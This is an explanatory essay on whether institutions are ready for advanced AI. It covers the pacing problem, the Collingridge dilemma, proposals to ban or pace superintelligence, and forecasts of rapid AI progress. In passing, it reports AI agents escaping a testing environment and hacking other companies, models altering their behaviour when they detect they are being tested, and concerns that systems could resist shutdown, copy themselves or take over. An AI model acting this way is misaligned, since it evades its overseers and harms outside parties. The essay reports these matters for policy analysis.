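# Is humanity prepared for advanced AI? Institutional capacity, governance gaps and irreversible change

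## What being prepared would mean, and why technology outruns its rules

Preparedness for advanced AI is the ability of governments, companies and researchers to understand AI as it grows more capable, to govern it, and to correct mistakes. Advanced AI means AI that matches or exceeds skilled people at most intellectual work, including work on AI itself. Much of the disagreement about whether humanity is prepared comes from different meanings of "prepared". Someone who calls a government unprepared may mean that its officials do not know what the newest systems can do, that no law lets them intervene, that they would intervene too late, or that they could not undo the damage afterwards. A government could fix any one of these problems and still have the others.

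### The technology at the end of 2026

The core of a modern AI system is a model, a very large collection of numbers that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. During training, chips process huge amounts of data and adjust the numbers until the outputs improve. Running the trained model is called inference, and it takes far fewer chips. Compute is the processing power of the chips used for training or inference. The finished numbers are called the model's weights. They are stored in a file that anyone who has it can copy, so a company that publishes a model's weights cannot take them back.

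A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Many now work as agents, pursuing a goal over many steps and using software tools, whereas older systems answered one question at a time. Alignment is the effort to make a model's goals and behaviour match what people intend. Recursive self-improvement is AI doing a growing share of the research that produces the next, stronger AI.

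As of early December 2026, AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. AI writes most of the code at the leading AI companies and does a growing share of their research, so recursive self-improvement has begun in at least a modest form. These companies also have stronger models that they have not released, so outsiders who test only the released models are studying systems that are behind the frontier.

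### Knowledge, legal power, timing and recovery

*Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article about environmental and safety hazards, divides what a society needs to manage them into knowledge and control. Knowledge means understanding what the risks are, which activities cause them and how. Control means having the technical competence, administrative capacity and legal authority to act on the risks, with enough political support to use them. For AI, it helps to treat timing and recovery separately, because a well-informed agency with strong legal powers can still be slow, and one that acts quickly may still be unable to repair the damage.

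Knowledge depends partly on how people interpret incomplete information. The article describes work by Ludwig, Hilborn and Walters on fisheries, where nobody knows exactly how much fishing a stock can bear. Political pressure pushes officials to interpret that uncertainty optimistically, so they permit too much fishing, and this bias causes much of the harm. People could interpret an ambiguous safety test on a profitable AI model with the same bias.

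A risk can fall outside existing legal powers. The AI Act is the European Union's main law on AI. *The closing window for AI governance*, an analysis by the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, reports that many of the issues it examined are outside the Act's scope, including defence, labour market disruption and the concentration of power. A governance gap exists where no body has the duty, the knowledge or the power to act on a risk.

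The ability to recover can make up for a good deal of poor foresight and late regulation. As *Social Control of Technological Risks* recounts, industrial countries put millions of dirty cars on the road before they began to clean them up. Controls caught up over the following decades, and the outcome was tolerable. But according to the article, this pattern counts as a success only if nature does not collapse suddenly or irreversibly while the rules are catching up. How much late regulation matters for AI depends on whether society can likewise avoid sudden or irreversible harm in the meantime.

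### The pacing problem

Acting in time is difficult, largely regardless of the quality of particular officials, because legal institutions cannot change as fast as the technology they govern. This is called the pacing problem. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026), which credits the idea to Marchant and colleagues and to Moses, calls it structural, which implies that diligence alone would not solve it. The writer Larry Downes gave the best-known wording in 2009: "technology changes exponentially, but social, economic, and legal systems change incrementally".

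Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism* (2018) quotes that line and gives three causes. Engineers combine existing technologies into new ones, helped by steadily cheaper computing. People adopt new tools quickly and soon expect better ones. Governments have become worse at adapting.

For AI, the mismatch can be roughly quantified. Using figures available in mid-2025, the Centre for Future Generations estimated that training compute was growing four to five times a year and that the efficiency of training methods was rising about threefold a year. Together, these multiply "effective" compute, meaning compute adjusted for how well developers use it, by 12 to 15 times a year. The AI Act took over three years to pass, and three years at those rates would multiply effective compute by between 1,700 and 3,400. Abilities do not rise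 in proportion to compute, so this figure overstates how dated the Act was on the day it passed. But the think tank also expects the Act to be difficult to amend, so the gap can keep widening after the law is in force.

Recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up AI research, could make this worse. The think tank argues that it could fit years of expected progress into months. Consultations, votes and court challenges would not automatically get shorter. Officials can use AI too, and the think tank sees promise in automated threat detection, but faster analysis does not give parliaments more sitting days.

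Sceptics accept that law lags behind technology but deny that the lag is a disaster. The Technology Liberation Front, a blog whose stated purpose is to keep politicians' hands off the internet, argues that societies and technologies keep adjusting to each other and that people "muddle through". It adds that new technology strengthens governments as well as those who evade them, and that scholars who call for early control seldom say what that would involve. *Architecture Without an Architect* (2026) argues that AI mostly speeds up and changes activities that existing jurisdictions already cover, and that some early attempts to regulate the internet overreached.

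This argument is persuasive for AI in ordinary use. A medicines regulator, for example, can judge an AI-designed drug by the same rules as any other drug. The argument is less persuasive for dangers that arise in the model itself, before anyone has sold a product to a patient or a bank, because at that stage there may be no regulator responsible for checking the model.

### The Collingridge dilemma

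Faster lawmaking would still leave a harder problem, which the British scholar David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A technology is easy to change early on, but nobody yet knows enough about its consequences to say what should change. Then, "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (Collingridge, quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018).

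Collingridge's dilemma differs from the pacing problem, although the Technology Liberation Front treats the two as nearly the same. A parliament that could pass a law overnight would have no pacing problem, but it would still face Collingridge's dilemma because it would not know which law to pass.

Technologies are so hard to change at the later stage because they have become entrenched. Other technologies come to depend on the first one, until it keeps to its path "like a train on a track", as Liebert and Schmidt put it in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* (2010). Firms, workers and customers also develop an interest in keeping things as they are.

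Electricity supply was one of Collingridge's own cases, and Genus and Stirling describe how planners get locked into building large power stations. Planners have to decide well in advance how much generating capacity to build. Because they fear shortages, they assume generous growth in demand and build more large central power stations, the established way to meet it. Electricity becomes plentiful and consumers adjust by using more, so the forecast appears to have been right and the next one is generous too. Collingridge called this the hedging circle. It continues because planners think of error as supplying too little power, so another big station always looks safer than local generation or better efficiency, even when it is not.

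Collingridge's remedy for the difficulty of controlling technology was to stop relying on prediction and to prefer decisions that are easy to correct. *The fallibilist theory of value and its application to decision making*, Collingridge's 1979 thesis, already contains the reasoning that any decision may turn out to be wrong, so decisions that people can easily reverse are worth more. Genus and Stirling list what to look for. One test is the control cost, which is the cost of applying a remedy to a mistaken decision. Another is whether a technology is insensitive to error, meaning that people can find and fix a mistake quickly and end up little worse off than if they had chosen correctly. Where the control cost is unknown, Collingridge advised choosing options with low fixed costs, so that less money is lost if they fail. The warning signs are long lead times, large units, heavy capital spending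 and dependence on specialised infrastructure.

In an invented example, planners expect to need 1,000 extra megawatts. One large station would supply them for $1 billion. Small units of 100 megawatts cost 30 percent more per megawatt, but the planners can order them one at a time. If the forecast is right, the small units cost $1.3 billion, which is $300 million more than the large station. If the true need is only 400 megawatts, the planners stop after four units and spend $520 million, which saves $480 million. The flexible option is therefore cheaper on average if the chance of the lower need is above about 38 percent (300 divided by 780).

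Standard decision theory requires an estimate of that chance. Collingridge objected that such theories need a great deal of factual information that is rarely available for real decisions. A planner who cannot estimate the odds can still see which choice is reversible.

### Where the dilemma holds and where it does not

Lead in petrol complicates the claim that early effects are unknown. Collingridge knew the subject well and supervised McEvoy's (1979) thesis on how to eliminate the additive. Researchers at General Motors first tried lead in 1921 to stop engines from knocking. According to *Ethyl lead gas history*, other additives were known, but the company's researchers believed lead would make more money. The European Environment Agency's *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'* recounts that Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiology professor, warned a conference in the 1920s that lead was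 as serious a menace to public health as infectious disease, and that conditions would worsen only gradually.

For a long time, the influential research on lead exposure came largely from one expert, Kehoe, the leading scientific authority on environmental lead in the 1930s. His findings were the basis for a threshold for safe exposure that was wrong. Genus and Stirling report that Collingridge's work treats the domination of a field by a few experts as a general hazard. Herbert Needleman's results began to appear in 1979. He analysed thousands of children's milk teeth and found that average IQ scores were four points lower among those with more exposure to lead, according to Mike Sutton's history of leaded petrol for *Chemistry World*. The Lead Industries Association asked Congress to abandon or delay legislation.

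The second half of the dilemma fits this history well, but the first half fits only loosely, since the early danger was disputed rather than unknown. AI looks more like the case of lead, because there are plenty of warnings about it and the difficulty is deciding which to act on while companies and experts disagree.

Collingridge saw nuclear power as the technology that showed the dilemma most strongly, yet *Social Control of Technological Risks* counts it among the successes of risk management. The article projects no public deaths from radiation at Three Mile Island, the one large commercial reactor failure in the United States. For Chernobyl, it gives about 35 deaths soon after the accident and about 4,000 projected early deaths from cancer, a small fraction of the deaths it estimates coal-fired power causes in the United States every year. It attributes this success to layers of redundant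 safety equipment and the small number of sites, which are run by technically competent organisations. This doesn't answer the complaint that reactors are slow and expensive to abandon, but it suggests that people can run an entrenched and dangerous technology safely under the right conditions.

Frontier AI meets some of those conditions, since training the largest models takes so much compute that few companies can do it. But a general-purpose model also resembles all of the article's hardest cases at once: some of its risks have newly identified causes, some depend on how people respond to the invention, and its capabilities are diffuse and weakly defined.

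Collingridge's remedy has weaknesses. Liebert and Schmidt point out that he was not very specific about what "early" and "late" mean, and warn that taking his criteria seriously could mean that nobody develops new technologies. Genus and Stirling add that he never said how to determine who counts as affected by a technology, or how those people would gain real influence over it. Both gaps matter in practice for AI, because almost everyone is affected, and people who agree that decisions should stay easy to correct can still disagree about whether the stage when correction is easy has already passed.

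### Three views

Some people conclude that AI development must stop or slow down until institutions catch up. Others think that safe AI would still find society unready, because so much else would change at the same time, and that preparation must therefore cover far more than AI safety. Still others expect existing institutions to adapt as AI spreads, as they have with earlier technologies. The disagreement comes down to a few questions:

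- Is there a point of no return, a time after which people can no longer significantly change how the AI transition goes, and could anyone see it coming?
- If some mistakes are irreversible, does that justify acting before the evidence is in? Part of the answer depends on option value, which is what it is worth to keep a choice open until more is known.
- How capable are the governments, companies and research groups that would have to act, separately and together?
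- Can people keep the transition reversible, and at what cost in benefits delayed or lost?

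## The view that humanity is unprepared and AI development must stop or slow down

Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, one of the companies leading AI development. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) opens by comparing political institutions to Treebeard, the tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello to another tree. The comparison illustrates the pacing problem, in which technology develops faster than institutions can respond. If institutions cannot speed up enough, the other way to close the gap is to slow AI down.

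People who want AI development to stop or slow down disagree about how far to go. Some want governments to ban the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. Others want companies to keep improving their models, but slowly enough for safety work and oversight to keep up.

### The case for prohibition

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, and the campaign group ControlAI argue that nobody can yet align a superintelligence and that nobody could correct a failure afterwards. They conclude that governments should ban anyone from building one.

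Andrea Miotti, ControlAI's founder, explains the reasoning in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026). Engineers train modern AI systems rather than writing them line by line, so the systems are opaque even to them. Miotti cites Amodei's estimate that people understand maybe three percent of what happens inside a model. He argues that AI's abilities are growing much faster than research into controlling them. A breakthrough in that research by one scientist would not be enough, because without government intervention nobody could stop another company or country from rushing ahead.

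The point about rushing ahead is a strong argument for binding rules, even if alignment proves easier than Miotti thinks. But it would equally support a law requiring every developer to use the breakthrough. The case for a ban instead depends on Miotti's claim that there is "no technical solution in sight", which would leave such a law with nothing to require.

In *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI*, Bilge and Miotti (2026) argue that testing cannot make up for developers' poor understanding of their models, because a test can show that a model has a dangerous ability but not that it lacks one. Models can increasingly tell when they are being tested, and they change their behaviour. Testing an agent also requires running it, which can itself be dangerous. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a testing environment and hacked into other companies.

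The objection about missing abilities applies to tests of almost anything. Engineers cannot load a bridge in every possible way, but they have a good theory of how steel behaves, and they can use it to predict the effects of loads they did not try. AI developers have no comparable theory of their models, so they learn less when a model passes a test.

On this view, superintelligence differs from dirty cars or leaded petrol because nobody could correct a failure. Des Browne, a former UK defence secretary, argues in *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late* (2026) that superintelligent systems could improve themselves, copy themselves and resist a shutdown, none of which a nuclear weapon can do. People might also not notice the danger approaching. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, argued in *TIME* in 2023 that the key thresholds beyond human-level intelligence may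 not be obvious and that nobody can calculate in advance what happens when. If Browne and Yudkowsky are right, Collingridge's advice to prefer decisions that people can easily correct would rule out building superintelligence.

Browne also recalls that before the first atomic test, in 1945, some of the scientists worried that the explosion could ignite the atmosphere. They calculated that this was extraordinarily unlikely and went ahead. Nobody has done an equivalent calculation for superintelligence, so AI developers are far from meeting the standard that weapons scientists met. This doesn't show that the risk is high, because nobody has the theory needed to calculate the risk, whether high or low. The comparison does support placing the burden of proof on developers, as Browne and more than 800 other prominent figures did in a 2025 statement. They called for a prohibition on developing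 superintelligence until there is scientific consensus that it can be done safely, and widespread public consent.

#### Whether a ban could work

Miotti argues that governments could enforce a ban because building powerful AI is a large industrial process. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes almost all of the most advanced AI chips, and only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, builds the machines needed to make them. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the best AI chips. The data centres use as much power as small cities and are visible from space. The Federation of American Scientists used freely available satellite images to map the construction of a large data centre in the United Arab Emirates between 2024 and 2025.

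Under Miotti's treaty, each member country would prevent anyone from building superintelligence on its territory. Members would deter outsiders with export controls, sanctions and cooperation between intelligence services. Miotti expects governments to accept this because no country gains from a technology that could overpower its security forces.

Miotti acknowledges that better algorithms and smaller, more efficient chips could make this kind of monitoring impossible within a few years by shrinking the resources needed to develop advanced AI. Miotti uses this as a reason to hurry, but it is also a weakness, since a ban enforced through large data centres would get harder to enforce every year unless governments also restricted research on algorithms and chips. Yudkowsky's point about thresholds raises another difficulty. If nobody can see the threshold, a regulator would have to stop development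 well short of it and would probably forbid some useful and harmless systems.

Nuclear non-proliferation is a weaker precedent for a superintelligence treaty than it looks. Miotti notes that people once thought non-proliferation hopeless too, and that no country has detonated a nuclear weapon in conflict since 1945. But nine countries now have nuclear weapons. The nuclear record is mostly one of countries owning these weapons without using them, whereas a superintelligence treaty would fail as soon as one country built a superintelligence.

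Politicians have started to take up the idea, with bills to ban superintelligent AI in both the United States and Britain (Perrigo, 2026, *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*). More than 70 British MPs and peers asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support the British bill, which the MP Alex Sobel introduced, but the government answered that a ban was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). A week later, in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) urged governments not to wait for "another warning shot".

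### The case for slowing down

The best-known call from inside the AI companies is *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter that employees published on 28 July. By 2 August it had 1,324 signatures, according to Willison (2026). The signatories include Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind.

The signatories write that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They say society may therefore need "the option to buy time". Their only request is that the US government support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed to pace automated AI development deliberately. The text doesn't commit anyone to slow down or specify when a slowdown should happen.

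They ask for tools because of a problem that Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes. Suppose two companies would both rather slow down together than race. Each still has a reason to race, because racing wins the market if the other slows down and avoids losing it if the other races. So both race, an outcome neither wanted. A promise to slow down changes little unless each company can check that the other is keeping it. Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher who signed, wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally".

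The letter's cautious wording probably helps explain why such a range of people signed it. A person could sign it while thinking that companies should slow down immediately, in several years, or perhaps never. OpenAI's statement, reproduced in the writer Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, puts the need for pacing "at some point in the future".

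In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models, and gave two reasons. The first is recursive self-improvement. Amodei argues that AI has advanced drastically faster since roughly the summer of 2026, mainly because AI is helping to build its successors, and that its progress could outpace people's ability to control it. The second is the incident with OpenAI's agents. They did little damage, but Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a similarly misaligned but more capable swarm could use a network of hijacked computers to take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

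The proposal has three parts. Companies would give outside evaluators access much like an employee's, a step Anthropic committed to taking on its own. Companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, with government support because some of that coordination is legally difficult. Democratic governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

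#### Why now and not in 2023

In March 2023 an open letter asked all AI laboratories to pause, for at least six months, the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time. Yudkowsky refused to sign because he thought six months was too little. Amodei thinks the pause made little sense because researchers would have had nothing useful to do with the time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently as agents and were not capable of significant deception or cyberattacks. Amodei writes that studying their alignment risks was like trying to learn human psychology from experiments on bacteria.

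Current models misbehave in ways that researchers can study, which makes extra time more useful. Amodei believes that spending an extra year or two on alignment before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

In Collingridge's terms, Amodei is claiming that AI has reached a stage where people know enough to say what should change and can still change it. That is plausible for alignment research, which needs models to experiment on, but much less convincing for institutions. Parliaments could have started hiring experts or drafting powers of inspection before seeing a deceptive model, and laws as slow to pass as the EU's AI Act need an early start. Amodei says that more time for public deliberation is surely a good thing, but that was also true in 2023.

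### Pausing or pacing

In November, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Amodei's reasons are that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the benefits are great, and that developers can build AI safely. Amodei writes that people can make the risks "very small" with the right choices, and that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe safe development was impossible.

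The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, replied the next day. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that keeping risk very small requires many years of slowdown, because researchers are more than a year or two away from knowing with high confidence how to align a superintelligence. The American lead over China is nowhere near that long, so the slowdown has to be international. The group proposes pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, both to buy time and to show China that the United States is serious, and then trying very hard to negotiate a deal. If talks failed and China seemed determined to race, it would favor resuming development as slowly as possible without losing. Thomas Larsen, who presented the group's plan in July with Daniel Kokotajlo, told Axios that the two want development to take "many, many years, maybe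 a decade or so" (*First look*, 2026).

| | Prohibition (Miotti) | Long pause and treaty (Lifland) | Pacing (Amodei) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can developers make superintelligence safe? | No solution is in sight | Perhaps, after many years of work | Yes, with the right choices |
| What should happen now? | Governments ban its development | Companies pause AI research and development while governments negotiate | Companies keep training models, more slowly and under outside inspection |
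| What about China? | No country gains from superintelligence, so China could agree to a ban | Seek a deal, and resume slowly only if talks fail | Keep the lead, and coordinate where possible |
| Premise it rejects | That alignment research will be ready in time | That a slowdown in one country can last long enough | That a halt is feasible or desirable |

Most of this dispute depends on how much extra time alignment needs and how far ahead the United States is. If the lead is two years and alignment needs one extra year, American companies can slow down on their own and still be first. If alignment needs eight extra years, they cannot, and the choice is between a treaty and the risk of building advanced AI before alignment is solved. Amodei and Lifland both take Chinese competition seriously, and they disagree mainly about how much extra time alignment needs, which nobody knows how to measure.

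The measures now proposed are closer to Amodei's number. One legislative principle in the November essay is a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before developers use a much stronger model to help build the next one. Lifland estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, which is helpful but far from "many years".

Anthropic's continued development of AI depends on Amodei's confidence that developers can build it safely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it, and adds that no other position could justify Anthropic's strategy of leading the race in order to improve it. Mowshowitz concedes that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but it is unclear whether they will work as well on systems much more capable than the people supervising them. Lifland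 calls the companies' plans to have AI speed up safety research "nebulous".

Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher who recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, turns Amodei's point about authoritarian states into an argument for pausing. In Constantin's *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (2026), Christiano says that "extremely unsophisticated actors" recently got into the systems of both OpenAI and Anthropic, with enough access to extract most of their algorithmic work. If companies keep improving their methods while their security is this weak, an adversary can steal the methods and get ahead just when the companies need to slow down. Christiano wants them to stop improving their training algorithms until they have fixed their security, which would take months at least, and possibly 6 to 12.

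This is a serious problem for the argument from competition, because a lead offers little protection if a rival can steal it. But the pause Christiano proposes would end once security was good enough, so his argument does not support a permanent ban. He thinks a pause would be reasonably likely if everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on it, but admits that few people share his view of what the companies should do.

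### The forecasts behind the urgency

Slowing down matters much more if the dangerous period is months away rather than decades away. On 10 November 2026, the AI Futures Project forecast that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would probably arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely only on AI researchers than on a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) also gives a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

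The biggest single influence on them was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and their risks, and it had unusually deep access to the company. It estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, with anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast being unsurprising, and guessed that AI itself caused perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. The forecasters took this to mean that AI alone was multiplying the pace of progress by about 1.7. They then predicted the arrival of the superhuman researcher in several ways:

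| Method | Predicted arrival |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth of AI's "research taste" (roughly, its skill at choosing experiments) in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend self-reported gains in staff productivity exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how far it has automated research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the rate at which the speed-up grows with each point on a general index of AI ability | July or December 2027 |
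| Run the group's own model of AI progress, keeping only the runs that match an AI speed-up of 1.7 | February 2027 |

The close agreement between these dates is weaker evidence of their accuracy than it seems, because several of the methods draw on data about one company over a short recent period, and an error in that data would move several dates at once. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of the redacted evidence was open to several plausible interpretations. The straight-line and exponential methods also ignore any further speed-up from automation, so their dates could be too late.

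The group has both overestimated and underestimated the pace of AI progress. Its scenario *AI 2027*, published in 2025, described a takeoff to superintelligence during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress in the first year had run at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, a figure they later raised to about 75 percent. The group's later forecasts were too slow. In April 2026 Kokotajlo moved his expected date for automating the work of software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028 (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*).

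The August update was more embarrassing. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead reported that their dates had hardly changed and that they felt somewhat more confident. Three months later, METR's report implied an acceleration to which even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4 percent chance. A forecast that can move by more than a year because of one report could move back again. Still, the group publishes its misses and has revised its dates in both directions.

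Other forecasters have mostly done worse. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions by different groups. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best record at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, but anyone who had read their "six months" as 6 to 18 months would have predicted well.

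Some forecasts have greatly underestimated AI progress in mathematics. In August 2025, Todd expected AI to score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94 percent by September of that year. In a December 2024 survey of more than a thousand AI researchers, the median estimate of when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one such problem in September 2026.

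These results count against dismissing short timelines as hype. They are weaker support for alarm, because Todd mostly scored forecasts about benchmarks, revenue and mathematics, and nobody has a track record at forecasting loss of control. Most forecasters also correctly predicted that AI would have no large effect on economic output or employment by now.

Opening the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, Christiano said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, in which AI systems with their own goals would run things and neither an ordinary person nor a president could stop them. Christiano put the risk at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible, as Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless*. Christiano told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the risk for the next year alone looked "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk".

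Christiano based these figures on judgement, not a model. His evidence included METR's assessment and hundreds of mathematical results that AI systems produced in about a month. His reasoning also draws on alignment, where he thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). A reader who doubts the exact numbers can still take the comparison seriously. An annual risk of either 10 percent or 1 percent would justify great expense if the outcome were permanent, though the lower risk would leave more time to choose the right response.

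### The charge of self-interest

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", which is when an industry shapes regulation to serve itself (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, December 2026). A large company can afford auditors and lawyers that a new rival cannot, and a limit on the speed of progress may protect whichever company is ahead when the limit begins.

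Amodei answers that Anthropic has often given up revenue, or substantial parts of its commercial lead, for the sake of its mission. Mowshowitz finds the record mixed, with Anthropic sometimes doing the right thing when it hurt the company and sometimes not. A better reply is that many people who want stricter limits have no AI company to protect. ControlAI, MIRI and the AI Futures Project all want stricter limits than Amodei does, and a ban on superintelligence would forbid what the leading companies are trying to build. Browne has the opposite suspicion about the companies, that their chief executives now "cloud the issue" of extinction in the hope of avoiding regulation.

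The charge has more force against the design of Amodei's plan than against the motives behind it. Amodei writes that coordinated pacing would let the leading companies do their safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". That makes it easier for them to agree, but it is also what a leading company would want from regulation. Legislators who adopt such a plan could reduce the problem by applying the expensive requirements only to the most capable models and by letting someone other than the companies decide when progress is too fast. They would also need to see the evidence for themselves, and Anthropic kept most of the best evidence about its own acceleration out of METR's public report.

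## The view that making AI safe is not enough and society must prepare for many upheavals at once

Even if a slowdown works and researchers learn to align the most capable AI, the person or government controlling it could still use it to design weapons, run an army without soldiers, or take resources in space before anyone has agreed on who owns them.

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, argue that society should prepare now for many upheavals at once. They define an intelligence explosion as a very rapid and sustained rise in the collective abilities of AI systems. MacAskill, a moral philosopher, and Moorhouse both publish with Forethought, a research group that studies very fast AI progress. They reject an "all or nothing" view that they find common among people who expect superintelligence. On that view, either alignment fails and humanity permanently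 loses control, or it succeeds and people use AI to solve every other problem.

### A century of progress in ten years

The paper describes a thought experiment in which the last hundred years of discoveries all happen in the decade after 1925. The Manhattan Project starts in October 1926, and the first bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum.

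Faster change could alter the course of history because not everything would speed up equally. People would not think ten times faster, and elections and committee meetings would keep to their old schedules. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to living through the century at normal speed with everyone awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the Cuban Missile Crisis, wrote that a decision made within 24 hours would probably have been quite different and much riskier.

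They base this expected speed-up mostly on arithmetic. They measure AI's research effort by the number of human researchers needed to match it. In early 2025, the cost of running a model of a given ability was falling about tenfold a year, while the compute available for inference was growing about 2.5-fold. Multiplying the two rates gives 25-fold yearly growth in the number of AI "researchers" of a fixed ability, an increase of 2,400 percent. The number of human researchers grows by about 4 percent a year, so AI's research effort is growing about 600 times as fast.

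That comparison matters little until AI reaches parity, when it contributes about as much research effort as all human researchers together. MacAskill and Moorhouse think parity is likely within two decades and could come well within one. They then estimate how much AI research effort would grow in the ten years after parity.

| | Conservative scenario | Aggressive scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for training | No growth | 2x a year |
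| Efficiency of algorithms | 2.5x a year | 5x a year |
| Compute for inference | 2x a year | 2.5x a year |
| AI research effort after ten years | 10 million times higher | 100 trillion times higher |

The aggressive scenario includes a software feedback loop, in which AI improves its own software fast enough for progress to keep accelerating. This happens only if each doubling of research effort at least doubles the software's performance. Otherwise each round of improvement is smaller than the last and the acceleration stops. The estimated odds of such a loop are roughly even.

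More research effort does not bring proportionally more progress. The easiest discoveries come first, and researchers working at the same time get in each other's way. Using a standard model from growth economics that includes both effects, MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that a century of progress in a decade needs about 600 times as much research effort. They round this up to 1,000 and multiply by ten to allow for slow experiments and scarce laboratory equipment, which gives 10,000. The conservative scenario exceeds even that a thousandfold. (Their text at one point gives the conservative increase as ten billion-fold, which contradicts their own table, but the argument works with the smaller number.)

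A 10,000-fold increase over ten years requires growth of only about 2.5-fold a year, while MacAskill and Moorhouse start from 25-fold a year. Their conclusion therefore holds despite large errors in the growth rates, which are uncertain. The 90 percent confidence interval they cite for growth in the compute used in the largest training runs between 2022 and 2024 is 1.5-fold to 11.8-fold a year.

#### The weak point in the estimate

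The allowance for physical experiments is much less certain, because the factor of ten is a guess. If a field depends on drug trials that take years, a million extra AI researchers may speed it up only a little. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that average progress could still reach a century's worth if mathematics, computer science and simulation-heavy fields advanced enough, even if medicine made no progress. They add that AI could design far better experiments.

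This supports the headline claim but weakens its link to the dangers. A century of mathematical progress in ten years would not by itself produce drone swarms or asteroid mines, which also require laboratories and factories. The authors' case for those relies on a later "industrial explosion", in which robots build more robots and factories, and they expect its early stages to be relatively gradual. So far, AI has changed mathematics far more than the economy, which is consistent with such uneven progress.

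Critics also doubt that AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that such predictions rest on poorly supported assumptions about growth. One of his reasons, according to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary*, is that exponential improvements in hardware have brought only linear gains in tasks such as chess, weather prediction and protein folding. Thorstad was answering earlier philosophers, not MacAskill and Moorhouse. His point about hardware counts less against their basic calculation, which needs only more AI researchers of about human ability, than against their expectation that those researchers will also get much smarter.

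Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) analyses the feedback loop mathematically and finds that growth that approaches infinity in a finite time is harder to achieve than recent models suggested, because the time each cycle takes would have to shrink rapidly towards zero. Growth could still be faster than exponential without such rapid shrinking. A paper by Tom Davidson, summarised in Forethought's *Our research*, similarly concludes that shortages of training data would slow an intelligence explosion but not prevent one. These findings make it less certain whether a century of progress would take 3, 10 or 30 years, and several arguments for early preparation depend on the answer.

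### The grand challenges

MacAskill and Moorhouse call a development a grand challenge if the way people handle it significantly affects the value of present and future life. Loss of control to AI is one of them. The others include:

- New weapons, such as engineered pathogens and swarms of insect-sized drones. One deadly drone for every person on Earth would fit in a single large aircraft hangar.
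- Extreme concentration of power, in one country, one company or even one person.
- Lock-in of one group's values, for example through AI that stays loyal to a regime indefinitely.
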